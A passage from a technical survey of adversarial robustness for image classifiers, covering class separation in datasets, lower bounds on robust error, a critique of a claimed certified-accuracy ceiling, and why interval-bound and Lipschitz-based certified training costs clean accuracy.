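In both artificial tasks, an attacker can make inputs with different labels look the same. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is possible with real images. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image of another class in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the smallest distances in pixel levels, on a 0–255 scale. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

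| Dataset | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 188 | 207 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 56 | 8 |
| SVHN | 24 | 28 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 | 57 | 1.3 |

A few images are exceptions. For example, the SVHN figure for training images leaves out three of 73,257 images: two copies of the same picture with different labels, and one very noisy picture. Apart from such exceptions, every distance is more than twice the usual radius. On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of training images differs by 54 levels in some colour value, so an attacker who changes both by 8 levels cannot make them identical.

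Yang and colleagues then prove that enough distance between classes guarantees a perfect classifier. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all natural images of class $i$, and suppose that any two of these sets lie at least $2r$ apart. The classifier assigns each input to the nearest set:

$$
g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \operatorname{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big).
$$

A natural image is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. After a change smaller than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the nearest class is still the correct one. In the CIFAR-10 training set, an image changed by 8 levels is at most 8 levels from its own class and at least 46 from any other.

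The distances also vary slowly across the space of images, so the classifier's scores have a small Lipschitz constant near the data. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off and that it is not inherent in the data.

Their experiments support part of this. An adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of CIFAR-10's training images under a ten-step attack at 8/255, but only 43.5% of the test images. Networks can therefore be robust on their training images, much as the theorem predicts, and most of the failure appears on new images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the best TRADES network's accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%.

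The theorem doesn't show how to do better on new images, because its classifier needs the complete set of natural images in each class. With only the training images, we can assign a new image to the class of its nearest neighbour, but that class may be wrong. A CIFAR-10 test image lies at least 56 levels from every training image of another class, but it may be even further from every training image of its own class.

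### What a finite sample cannot show

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, whereas the theorem concerns whole distributions. They argue that nearly identical images with different labels must be rare, since the test sets contain almost none. They also object that the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed is unrealistic, because its random features make the classes overlap, while real classes appear to be separate.

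However, a sample from that task would pass the same separation test. If we drew 60,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, any two inputs would differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is at least the largest of these 10,000 differences, so even the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the attacker's radius of 0.06. The classes in the sample would look completely separate, although no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy on the task itself.

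Random points in thousands of dimensions are almost never close together. Two unrelated photographs of cats will usually differ by more than 54 levels in at least one pixel, just as photographs of a cat and a dog do. The classifier in the theorem would work equally well on random labels, as long as no two near-identical pictures received different labels.

The measured distances therefore rule out the simple explanation that benchmark images of different classes lie within the attacker's reach of each other, but they cannot rule out a trade-off that depends on many weak features.

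### Pairs that no classifier can tell apart

Classes can overlap a little without making robust classification impossible. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates how much error the overlap forces when two classes are equally common. If an attacker can turn a cat image and a dog image into the same picture, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. The lowest possible robust error therefore depends on how many such pairs one can form without using any image twice.

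Suppose there are 100 cats and 100 dogs, and at most 20 such pairs. Each pair costs at least one mistake, so the robust error is at least 20 out of 200, or 10%. Bhagoji and colleagues express the general result through optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost. A match costs nothing if the attacker can make the two inputs coincide and 1 otherwise. If $C$ is the lowest average cost, then

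$$
\text{lowest possible robust error} = \frac{1 - C}{2}.
$$

In the example, 80% of the images remain unmatched, so $C = 0.8$ and the lowest error any classifier can achieve is 10%.

Two classes can overlap without forcing a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. For example, two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −3 and 3, overlap everywhere because their tails never end. The best classifier splits the line at zero and has a clean accuracy of 99.87%. The same classifier is also the best one against changes of up to 1, with a robust accuracy of 97.7%. Bhagoji and colleagues show that in other Gaussian tasks the best boundary shifts with the attacker's radius, so a classifier has to give up some clean accuracy to be as robust as possible.

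On CIFAR-10, the lower bound on error is zero at the usual radii. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, derive the same relation with a simpler proof and use it to calculate the lowest possible error for CIFAR-10 and three other image sets. The distances Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10's ten classes imply that the bound stays at zero on the training images until the radius reaches about 27/255, half the smallest distance. Even at that radius, one pair of images forces only one mistake in 50,000. Bhagoji and colleagues found that real robust classifiers fall further behind the bound as the radius grows, most of all on CIFAR-10.

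These calculations use finite samples, so they have the same limitation as the distances. For 60,000 inputs from the task with one strong feature, the computed bound would be zero, even though the true lowest robust error is 5%. Pydi and Jog also calculate the bound for augmented datasets, which add altered copies of the original images. Some of these bounds are above zero, but they depend on the choice of alterations, which the original images don't determine.

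*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such bounds to multiple classes and to training losses such as cross-entropy. These more general bounds still require a good description of the data distribution.

Human vision offers indirect evidence about the whole distribution, since such small changes don't affect people. From this, Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, infer that accurate, robust classifiers exist and that the obstacle is the amount of data needed to learn one. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision can therefore show only that robustness is compatible with human accuracy, which may be lower than the 99.5% of the best ordinary network.

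### A claimed ceiling of 67.49%

Zhang and Sun (2024) reach a much more pessimistic result in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They calculate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10. The AD-CERT network already reaches 65.1% at the same radius, so if they are right, future classifiers can improve on it by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

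The figure applies to an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Zhang and Sun's project page presents it as a theoretical ceiling without giving the norm or the radius, so readers could wrongly compare it with results for other norms or radii. LipNeXt's 81.7%, for example, doesn't contradict the ceiling, because it is for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

The argument starts from the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on ordinary inputs. It is above zero when the same picture can have different labels. If a certain blurry picture is of a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of $1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$ over all pictures, where $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ belongs to class $k$.

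A robust classifier must give the same label to every picture in the neighbourhood of a natural image. Zhang and Sun represent this by convolving the data distribution with the neighbourhood, which spreads each labelled image evenly over slightly altered versions of itself. Where the altered images from different classes overlap, the label becomes less certain. They prove that this spreading can never lower the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve. With a radius of 0.15, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on one artificial dataset and from 5.39% to 9.66% on another.

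Averaging over a neighbourhood is a weaker test than checking the worst case, but it can still give an upper limit on robust accuracy. A classifier that is right everywhere in a neighbourhood is also right on average there, so no classifier's robust accuracy can exceed the best possible accuracy on the spread-out data. For the first artificial dataset, this limit is 90.76%.

Zhang and Sun take a further step to get their published ceilings. They give each point of the spread-out distribution its most likely label and spread these labels over the neighbourhoods again. They count all the spread-out data where different labels now meet as lost, and add the remaining uncertainty elsewhere to this loss. This reduces the ceiling for the first artificial dataset from 90.76% to 85.72%, close to their network's certified accuracy of 84.24%.

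The extra step can set the ceiling too low. Suppose every input of class A lies at 0 on a line, every input of class B lies at 2.5, and the radius is 1. A boundary at 1.25 classifies both correctly after any permitted change, so robust accuracy is 100%. The first spreading turns A into an even band from −1 to 1 and B into one from 1.5 to 3.5. The second extends A's label to cover −2 to 2 and B's to cover 0.5 to 4.5, so the labels overlap between 0.5 and 2. A quarter of each class's spread-out data lies in that overlap, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%.

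The mistake is to require robustness for the spread-out inputs instead of the natural ones, which in effect lets the attacker perturb each input twice. The proof that robust training aims at the spread-out distribution has a related gap. It expresses robustness as the average correctness over a neighbourhood, rounded down, so a neighbourhood that is 99% correct counts as zero, but the convolution only reproduces the average and leaves out the rounding.

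The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on an estimate of how likely each possible image is. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability on each training image and adds the bumps together. The width of the bumps determines how much the classes seem to overlap, and they don't state the width they used for CIFAR-10.

Without the bumps, the formula would give no overlap. The closest training images of different classes are 54 levels apart, and spreading both images by 2 levels twice narrows that gap by only 8. The whole loss of about 32.5 points therefore comes from the estimated density.

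Such an estimate is hard to trust in 3,072 dimensions. For a smooth density in $d$ dimensions, the squared error of a well-tuned estimate typically shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$ as the number of samples $n$ grows. Going from one sample to 50,000 reduces this factor more than a thousandfold in two dimensions, but by only 1.4% in 3,072. Photographs fill only a small part of the space, so the problem is easier than this suggests, but even with 30 effective dimensions the factor would be 28% of its starting value.

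The reported Bayes errors don't fit known results either. Zhang and Sun put them between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. No classifier can have an error rate below the Bayes error, yet the best ordinary network mislabels only about 0.5% of CIFAR-10's test images.

Zhang and Sun respond to the evidence on class separation by noting that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed on more than a third of them. Some of the images are clearly ambiguous to people. But ambiguity also limits clean accuracy, and the best network scores so high against the dataset's own labels that ambiguity can account for a loss of only about half a point.

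Zhang and Sun intend their limit to apply to any classifier, certified or not, so existing networks make it even less plausible. The teacher of the 2/255 AD-CERT network keeps 72.4% accuracy after AutoAttack at that radius. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on Bunzel's list keeps 75.3% at 8/255.

Attacks can miss weaknesses, so these results don't strictly refute the 67.49% ceiling. But for the ceiling to hold, there would have to be at least 7.8% of test images on which AutoAttack finds no way to fool Bunzel's best network with changes up to 8/255, even though a change within 2/255 would work. A standard set of attacks is very unlikely to miss that many. Since the formula is also faulty and the density estimate is unreliable, there is little reason to treat 67.49% as a real limit.

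Averages are better suited to a weaker guarantee that allows a small share of failures within each neighbourhood. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies the problem under this weaker guarantee.

### When a stable label is the wrong label

The data sets a hard limit once the radius is large enough. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey by moving each pixel value to the middle of the scale. A classifier gives that grey image a single label, so it can be both correct and robust only on images of that class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

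Well before that point, a permitted change can alter how people would label an image. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, and an ℓ2 radius of 3.2 lets an attacker erase ten white pixels. That may remove most of the top bar of a thin 7 and leave a 1. A certificate at this radius proves that the classifier will still label the altered image "7", which would be wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. They are the reverse of the panda case, because people see something different but the classifier's label stays the same. Further training for robustness at that radius makes the problem worse, because it teaches the classifier to ignore changes that matter.

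In an appendix, Zhang and Sun make the related point that if every possible image had to share its label with all its neighbours, every image would have the same label, because a chain of neighbours connects any two images. A useful classifier must therefore change its answer somewhere, so it is reasonable to demand robustness only around natural images, within a radius small enough to preserve their meaning.

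The usual radii for colour photographs are small enough to avoid this problem. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, even a change concentrated on one colour value removes nothing important. MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 is much closer to the limit. A digit is still legible at that radius, with strokes no darker than 0.7 on a background no lighter than 0.3, but at about 0.37 an attacker can make the two closest training images of different digits identical.

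## Why does training for provable bounds cost accuracy?

Training one network design in three ways separates the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to provability. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) report in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, that a seven-layer image classifier called CNN7 reaches 91.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lowers this by 2.6 points, to 88.7%. AD-CERT, which also trains the network for provable bounds, lowers it by another 9.5 points, to 79.2%. For the networks that Melis and colleagues trained at 8/255, the same two drops are 17.7 and 19.9 points.

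The way certified training works explains the second cost better than the data does, because the adversarially trained network at 2/255 withstands attacks on more images than the AD-CERT network does. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst loss within the radius. The bound is loose, so training has to change the network until the bound is tight enough to be useful, and those changes restrict what the network can learn.

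### How interval bounds become loose

Consider a network that takes a number $x$ between −1 and 1 and computes $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. This is the absolute value of $x$, so the output always lies between 0 and 1. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes its limits in three steps:

1. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in [−1, 1].
2. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each of the two ReLUs has an output in [0, 1].
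3. Adding the lower limits and then the upper limits gives [0, 2].

The computed maximum is twice the true one because IBP treats the two ReLUs as if they could both reach 1 at the same input. In fact, the first reaches 1 only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = -1$.

The same thing happens in every linear layer. If the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ have interval centres $c$ and half-widths $\delta$, then the outputs have

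$$
c' = Wc + b, \qquad \delta' = |W|\,\delta,
$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Removing the minus signs means that opposite effects of the same input can no longer cancel.

These errors multiply with depth. Suppose a layer turns two numbers $a$ and $b$ into $a+b$ and $a-b$, and a second identical layer turns those into $2a$ and $2b$. If $a$ and $b$ can each vary by 1 in either direction, the final numbers can each vary by 2. IBP computes 2 after the first layer but 4 after the second. Each further pair of layers doubles the true range and quadruples the computed one, so after ten layers the interval is 32 times too wide.

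The bounds for untrained networks are usually much looser than this. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) define tightness as the width of the true output range divided by the width of the interval IBP computes, so a tightness of 1 means the interval is exact. For two linear layers with random weights and 500 units between them, they calculate an average tightness of about 0.056, which makes the interval about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls exponentially as the network gets deeper.

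### Straight lines instead of intervals

Linear relaxations keep some of the information that intervals lose. In CROWN, one of the relaxations compared by Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, two straight lines enclose each ReLU. If the ReLU's input $v$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the lines are

$$
\lambda v \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l},
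$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 if $u$ is larger than $-l$ and 0 otherwise. CROWN substitutes these lines into one another from the output back to the input, so that opposite terms can cancel. In the small network above, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. They add up to exactly 1, so CROWN finds the true range.

With two inputs, linear bounds are no longer enough to find the exact maximum. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are both between −1 and 1, the true maximum of $\text{ReLU}(a+b) + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$ is 2. IBP gives an upper bound of 4. CROWN's upper lines add up to $a+2$, which gives an upper bound of 3.

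No other convex relaxation of the individual ReLUs can improve on 3. At $a=1$ and $b=0$, both ReLUs receive an input of 1. Any convex region that contains the graph of a ReLU from −2 to 2 must also contain the point with input 1 and output 1.5, so every such relaxation allows the two outputs to add up to 3.

Salman and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit matters in practice. They computed the best bounds that any method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give for trained networks, and they could still certify far fewer images than withstood attacks.

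Complete verifiers such as α,β-CROWN overcome the barrier by treating active and inactive ReLUs as separate cases. In the example, the largest value over the four cases is 2. This search is practical for a test set but far too slow to repeat for every image at every training step, so certified training has to use a looser bound or change the network to suit a looser bound.

### What minimising the bound does to the weights

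Certified training takes the usual loss, which is large when the correct class doesn't have a clear lead, and computes it from the worst scores that the bounds allow. In a two-class example from Mao, Müller and colleagues, the wrong class trails by at least 0.3 throughout the permitted region, so the network is robust, but the IBP bound allows the wrong class to lead by 0.6. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the lead of the wrong class, so the true worst loss is 0.55 and the bound gives 1.04. Nearly half of the training loss in this example comes from the looseness of the bound.

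One way to reduce that part is to choose weights for which IBP is accurate. Mao, Müller and colleagues work out exactly what this demands of a network with two linear layers. The intervals are exact for every input region if and only if, for each input $j$ and each output $i$,

$$
\Big|\sum_k W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}\Big| \;=\; \sum_k \big|W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}\big| .
$$

Here $k$ runs over the hidden units. The two sides are equal only if the input pushes the output in the same direction through every hidden unit. Making all weights positive is one way to achieve this.

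The condition also links the effects of different inputs on different outputs. Suppose every weight is nonzero and one bright pixel raises the "cat" score and lowers the "dog" score. Any other pixel that raises "cat" must then lower "dog", so no pixel can be evidence for both animals. With $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ directions of influence can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when $d=10$.

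Real classifiers have ReLUs and more layers, but within a small enough region around most images, each ReLU stays either on or off, so the network is linear. Mao and colleagues measured tightness in such regions for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. SABR and IBP-R both use interval bounds less strictly than plain IBP training. SABR applies them to part of the region, and IBP-R uses them as a mild penalty. The IBP-R accuracies come from its original paper.

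| Training | Radius | Tightness | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

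Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. At 2/255, plain IBP training makes the network far tighter than necessary, since IBP-R certifies the most images with a tightness of only 0.033. At 8/255, the two methods with the highest certified accuracy both have a tightness of at least 0.95. None of these methods provides a way to certify at this radius without such strong restrictions.

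Experiments with network size provide similar evidence. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train networks with 3 to 13 layers and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then dropped, even though more layers should make the training images easier to fit. Overfitting can't explain the drop, because it occurred on the training images themselves. Widening the network kept helping, though by less each time.

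### The paradox of certified training

Training with tighter bounds often makes results worse, although it should reduce the loss of accuracy if loose bounds restrict the network. On a small convolutional network for MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Jovanović and colleagues obtained 86.8% certified accuracy by training with IBP but only 70.2% with CROWN, which gives tighter bounds. A third relaxation, hBox, gave 83.7%.

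The hBox result is particularly odd because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network. It can therefore certify every image that IBP can, including on the network that IBP training produced, so a perfect training procedure using hBox would do at least as well as one using IBP. Weights that good exist, but gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that locally lowers the loss, fails to find them.

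Jovanović and colleagues identify two reasons. The first is that some tight bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose a network outputs $\text{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts $w$. For any $w$ between −1 and 1, the true minimum output is 1. When $w$ is zero or below, CROWN uses 0 as the lower line for the ReLU and computes this minimum correctly. When $w$ is positive, it uses the line $x+w$ instead, and the computed minimum becomes $w$. At $w = 0.01$, the bound is therefore 0.01 instead of 1. Gradient descent relies on the slope at the current weights, which doesn't reflect such a drop.

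The second reason is sensitivity. When the first layer's weights shift along a line, IBP bounds change in straight segments, while CROWN's bounds follow ratios of polynomials whose degree can be very high. For a network with three linear layers of 100 units, Jovanović and colleagues derive an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree, compared with 1 for IBP. Such curves can have many dips where gradient descent gets stuck.

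Across four datasets, no tighter relaxation consistently beat IBP. When they tried to repair the relaxations, removing the jumps usually made the bounds looser or more sensitive, and none of the repaired versions did better than IBP. These results support their explanation but don't prove it, because changing one property nearly always changed another.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanation by changing the loss instead of the relaxation. It replaced the loss at the current weights with the average loss over many slightly altered copies of those weights. Averaging turns a sudden jump into a gradual slope and flattens shallow dips. The paper used the DeepPoly relaxation, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. The table gives its certified accuracies for a three-layer network, in per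 cent.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

With smoothing, the tighter relaxation performs best in all four settings, as theory predicts, but it beats ordinary IBP training only at the two smaller radii. The smoothing procedure is a weak optimiser because it estimates the direction of improvement from a limited number of random changes to the weights, and it made IBP training worse in every setting. The worse results at the larger radii may therefore come from the procedure, the tighter bounds or both.

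A version that needs less computation averages the gradients at two altered copies of the weights. With CROWN bounds, it reached 72.6% clean and 59.3% certified accuracy on a wider five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A tuned version of MTL-IBP, a strong IBP-based method, reached 70.6% and 56.4% on the same network, so the tighter bounds improved both accuracies. Balauca and colleagues couldn't apply these bounds to CNN7 because CROWN takes too much computation on that network, and MTL-IBP on CNN7 still scores higher than anything they trained. The paradox is at least partly an optimisation problem that better training methods can reduce, but nobody has yet used this to achieve a new best result at the usual network size.

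### What kinds of network can exist?

Several theorems are about which networks can exist, whether or not training would find them. Baader and colleagues (2020) proved that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has interval bounds that are just as accurate. For the absolute value on [−1, 1], IBP on a suitable network would give an output interval such as [−0.01, 1.01] instead of [0, 2].

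The theorem applies to the nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues because its scores are distances, which are continuous. That classifier is perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. In that case, some ReLU network has 100% clean accuracy and can be certified by IBP on every image at any radius below half the separation. However, the theorem doesn't limit the network's size, and the construction requires the complete set of natural images in each class.

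Other theorems limit how exact the bounds can be. Mirman and colleagues proved that interval bounds cannot be exact for functions with points of non-invertibility, such as the absolute value, which changes direction at zero. Baader and colleagues (2024) showed that even the best relaxation of single ReLUs cannot be exact on any ReLU network that computes certain simple functions of several inputs. Mao and colleagues (2025) found that relaxations handling several ReLUs together are also inexact in general, although adding suitable units to the network or splitting the input region can make them exact.

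These limits don't contradict the existence theorem, because they concern exact bounds while the theorem allows a small error. A classifier doesn't need exact bounds. If the correct class leads by 0.3 in the worst case, a bound on that lead that is off by 0.2 still certifies the prediction. The limits therefore don't rule out a remedy within ordinary neural networks.

The barrier that Salman and colleagues found is different because it concerns bounds on networks that have already been trained. A better relaxation of single ReLUs cannot make those networks certifiable, but training can produce other networks for which the same relaxation works well.

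Training must still find a good network. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) analyses this step. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, if the network is wide enough, IBP training reaches a global optimum of the loss on the training images with high probability. This doesn't guarantee accuracy on new images.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

The most successful methods avoid some of the restriction by relying only partly on interval bounds. Müller and colleagues (2023) introduced SABR, which runs an attack to find an altered image with a high loss, then applies IBP to a small box around that image instead of the whole permitted region. With a permitted radius of 2/255 and a ratio of 0.4 between the two radii, the box has a radius of 0.8/255. A ratio of 1 gives plain IBP training, and a ratio of 0 gives adversarial training. On CNN7 at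 2/255, Mao, Müller and colleagues found that lowering the ratio from 1 to about 0.4 improved both clean and certified accuracy.

MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues (2024), computes the loss on an attacked image and the IBP loss on the full region, then takes a weighted average:

$$
\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}} .
$$

The true worst loss lies between the attack loss, which is a lower bound, and the IBP loss, which is an upper bound, so a suitable weighted average of the bounds can be closer to it than either. In the two-class example above, the true worst loss is 0.55 and the IBP loss is 1.04. If the attack finds the worst point, putting a weight of 0.9 on the attack loss and 0.1 on the IBP loss gives 0.60.

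The averaged loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, and neither is the loss in SABR. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the whole region after training.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues report in CTBENCH that plain IBP training gives CNN7 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy. SABR reaches 77.9% and 63.6%, and MTL-IBP reaches 78.8% and 64.4%. Relaxing the training bound raised clean accuracy by about 11 points and certified accuracy by about 8, so nearly half of the clean accuracy that plain IBP loses at this radius is lost without improving certified accuracy. At 8/255, MTL-IBP raises clean accuracy from plain IBP's 48.5% to 54.3%, but certified accuracy rises by only 0.1 points, to 35.4%.

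### Learning from a robust teacher

CC-DIST and AD-CERT also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture. CC-DIST, which De Palma introduced, matches the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT penalises any difference between the teacher's output probabilities on the clean image and the student's on an attacked version. As in MTL-IBP, a weighted IBP loss trains the network for certification.

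Imitation also changes the student's target scores. In ordinary adversarial training, increasing the correct class's lead always lowers the loss. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the student's best lead is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother.

They also tested imitation without any IBP loss. At 2/255, the student had 88.6% clean accuracy and 73.6% after attack, compared with 88.7% and 72.4% for the teacher, so imitation alone barely lowered clean accuracy. With the IBP loss included, clean accuracy was 79.2%, so the drop occurs when training has to make the network certifiable.

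Melis and colleagues compared CC-DIST and AD-CERT using the same teacher and settings. Averaged across CIFAR-10 at both radii and Tiny-ImageNet, CC-DIST had 1.7 points more clean accuracy and 3.5 points less certified accuracy than AD-CERT. On that evidence, CC-DIST loses about two points of certified accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gains.

However, the settings came from AD-CERT's own tuning. CC-DIST's originally published scores show a much better trade-off. On Tiny-ImageNet, for example, it gains 3.7 points of clean accuracy over AD-CERT and loses 0.3 points of certified accuracy. The published comparison may favour CC-DIST in turn, since its teacher was different. The trade-off depends heavily on such choices, so neither figure should count as a property of the method.

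Both methods certify slightly more images than MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and CC-DIST also has higher clean accuracy in every case. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raises clean accuracy from 36.0% to 43.8% while certified accuracy stays within 0.2 points. Some of the accuracy loss from earlier methods was therefore avoidable.

### How much of the progress was tuning?

Certified training has many settings, including the learning rate, the weight on the bound and the speed at which the radius grows during training. Researchers have often compared a carefully tuned new method with published scores for older ones. CTBENCH (Mao et al.) implemented the main methods in one library, corrected faulty handling of batch normalisation, a standard layer, and tuned each method systematically.

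Much of the apparent progress over IBP at large radii disappeared after tuning. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best published certified accuracy was 0.52 points above IBP's, but the lead fell to 0.15 after tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points. At 2/255, IBP gained 3.1 points from tuning, but MTL-IBP's lead only fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points, so most of that improvement is real.

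The methods also fail on the same images. Of 10,000 MNIST test images, 452 could not be certified at a radius of 0.3 on any of six networks, each trained with a different method. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be about zero. Mao and colleagues think this suggests that some images are intrinsically hard. But all six methods rely on IBP, so a shared weakness in training could produce the same pattern.

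Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods at a single setting, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They ran 300 automated trials per method and benchmark and kept the networks that no other network beat on both accuracies. Older methods did much better than their published scores. CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that combines interval and linear bounds, gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. SABR tended to be best for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy.

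Kaulen and colleagues found that at a radius of 8/255, every method they tested, including plain IBP, produced some of the best networks. They conclude that progress at larger radii has been marginal since IBP training began. Longer verification is unlikely to change this, because cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 left the best sets of CIFAR-10 networks unchanged.

They also found that scores are inflated because researchers commonly tune on the test images. When they tuned on a separate fifth of the training set, every set of results got worse. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop, but tuning on the test set is bound to inflate a method's score, so the true gap between certified and clean accuracy is probably somewhat wider than the published one.

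*Certified defences hurt generalisation* (2022) argued that networks trained with convex relaxations were less accurate and less robust than adversarially trained ones. This criticism still holds in part, but the claim about robustness is now too broad. In CTBENCH, the best certified method on MNIST at 0.3 keeps 94.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 93.8% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures are 36.1% and 35.9%. EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, is still ahead in both cases, with 95.0% and 42.5%.

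The claim about clean accuracy has held up better. On Tiny-ImageNet at a radius of 1/255, CC-DIST is only 3.0 points less accurate than the adversarially trained network, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap is still 23.6 points.

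## How much accuracy do Lipschitz-bounded networks give up?

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound need no interval bounds, since their design already limits how fast their scores can change, but they still lose accuracy. Chiron and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 and several robust versions on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network reached 93.0% clean accuracy, an adversarially trained version 87.0%, and the Lipschitz-bounded version with the best certified accuracy 76.9%. Robustness therefore accounts for roughly 6 points of the loss and provability for another 10. The Lipschitz-bounded network was also less robust than the adversarially trained one, with 53.0% accuracy after attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 61.9%.

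The constraint itself rules out very few classifiers, so most of those 10 points probably come from how researchers build and train such networks.

### From margin to certified radius

Suppose a network's Lipschitz constant is at most $L$ in the ℓ2 norm. Changing an image by a length $r$ then moves the list of class scores by a length of at most $Lr$. The margin falls fastest when the top score drops and its closest rival rises by the same amount $a$. The scores then move by $\sqrt{a^2 + a^2} = \sqrt{2}\,a$, and the margin shrinks by $2a$. A movement of $Lr$ can therefore reduce the margin by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$, which explains the formula for the certified radius:

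$$
\text{radius} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.
$$

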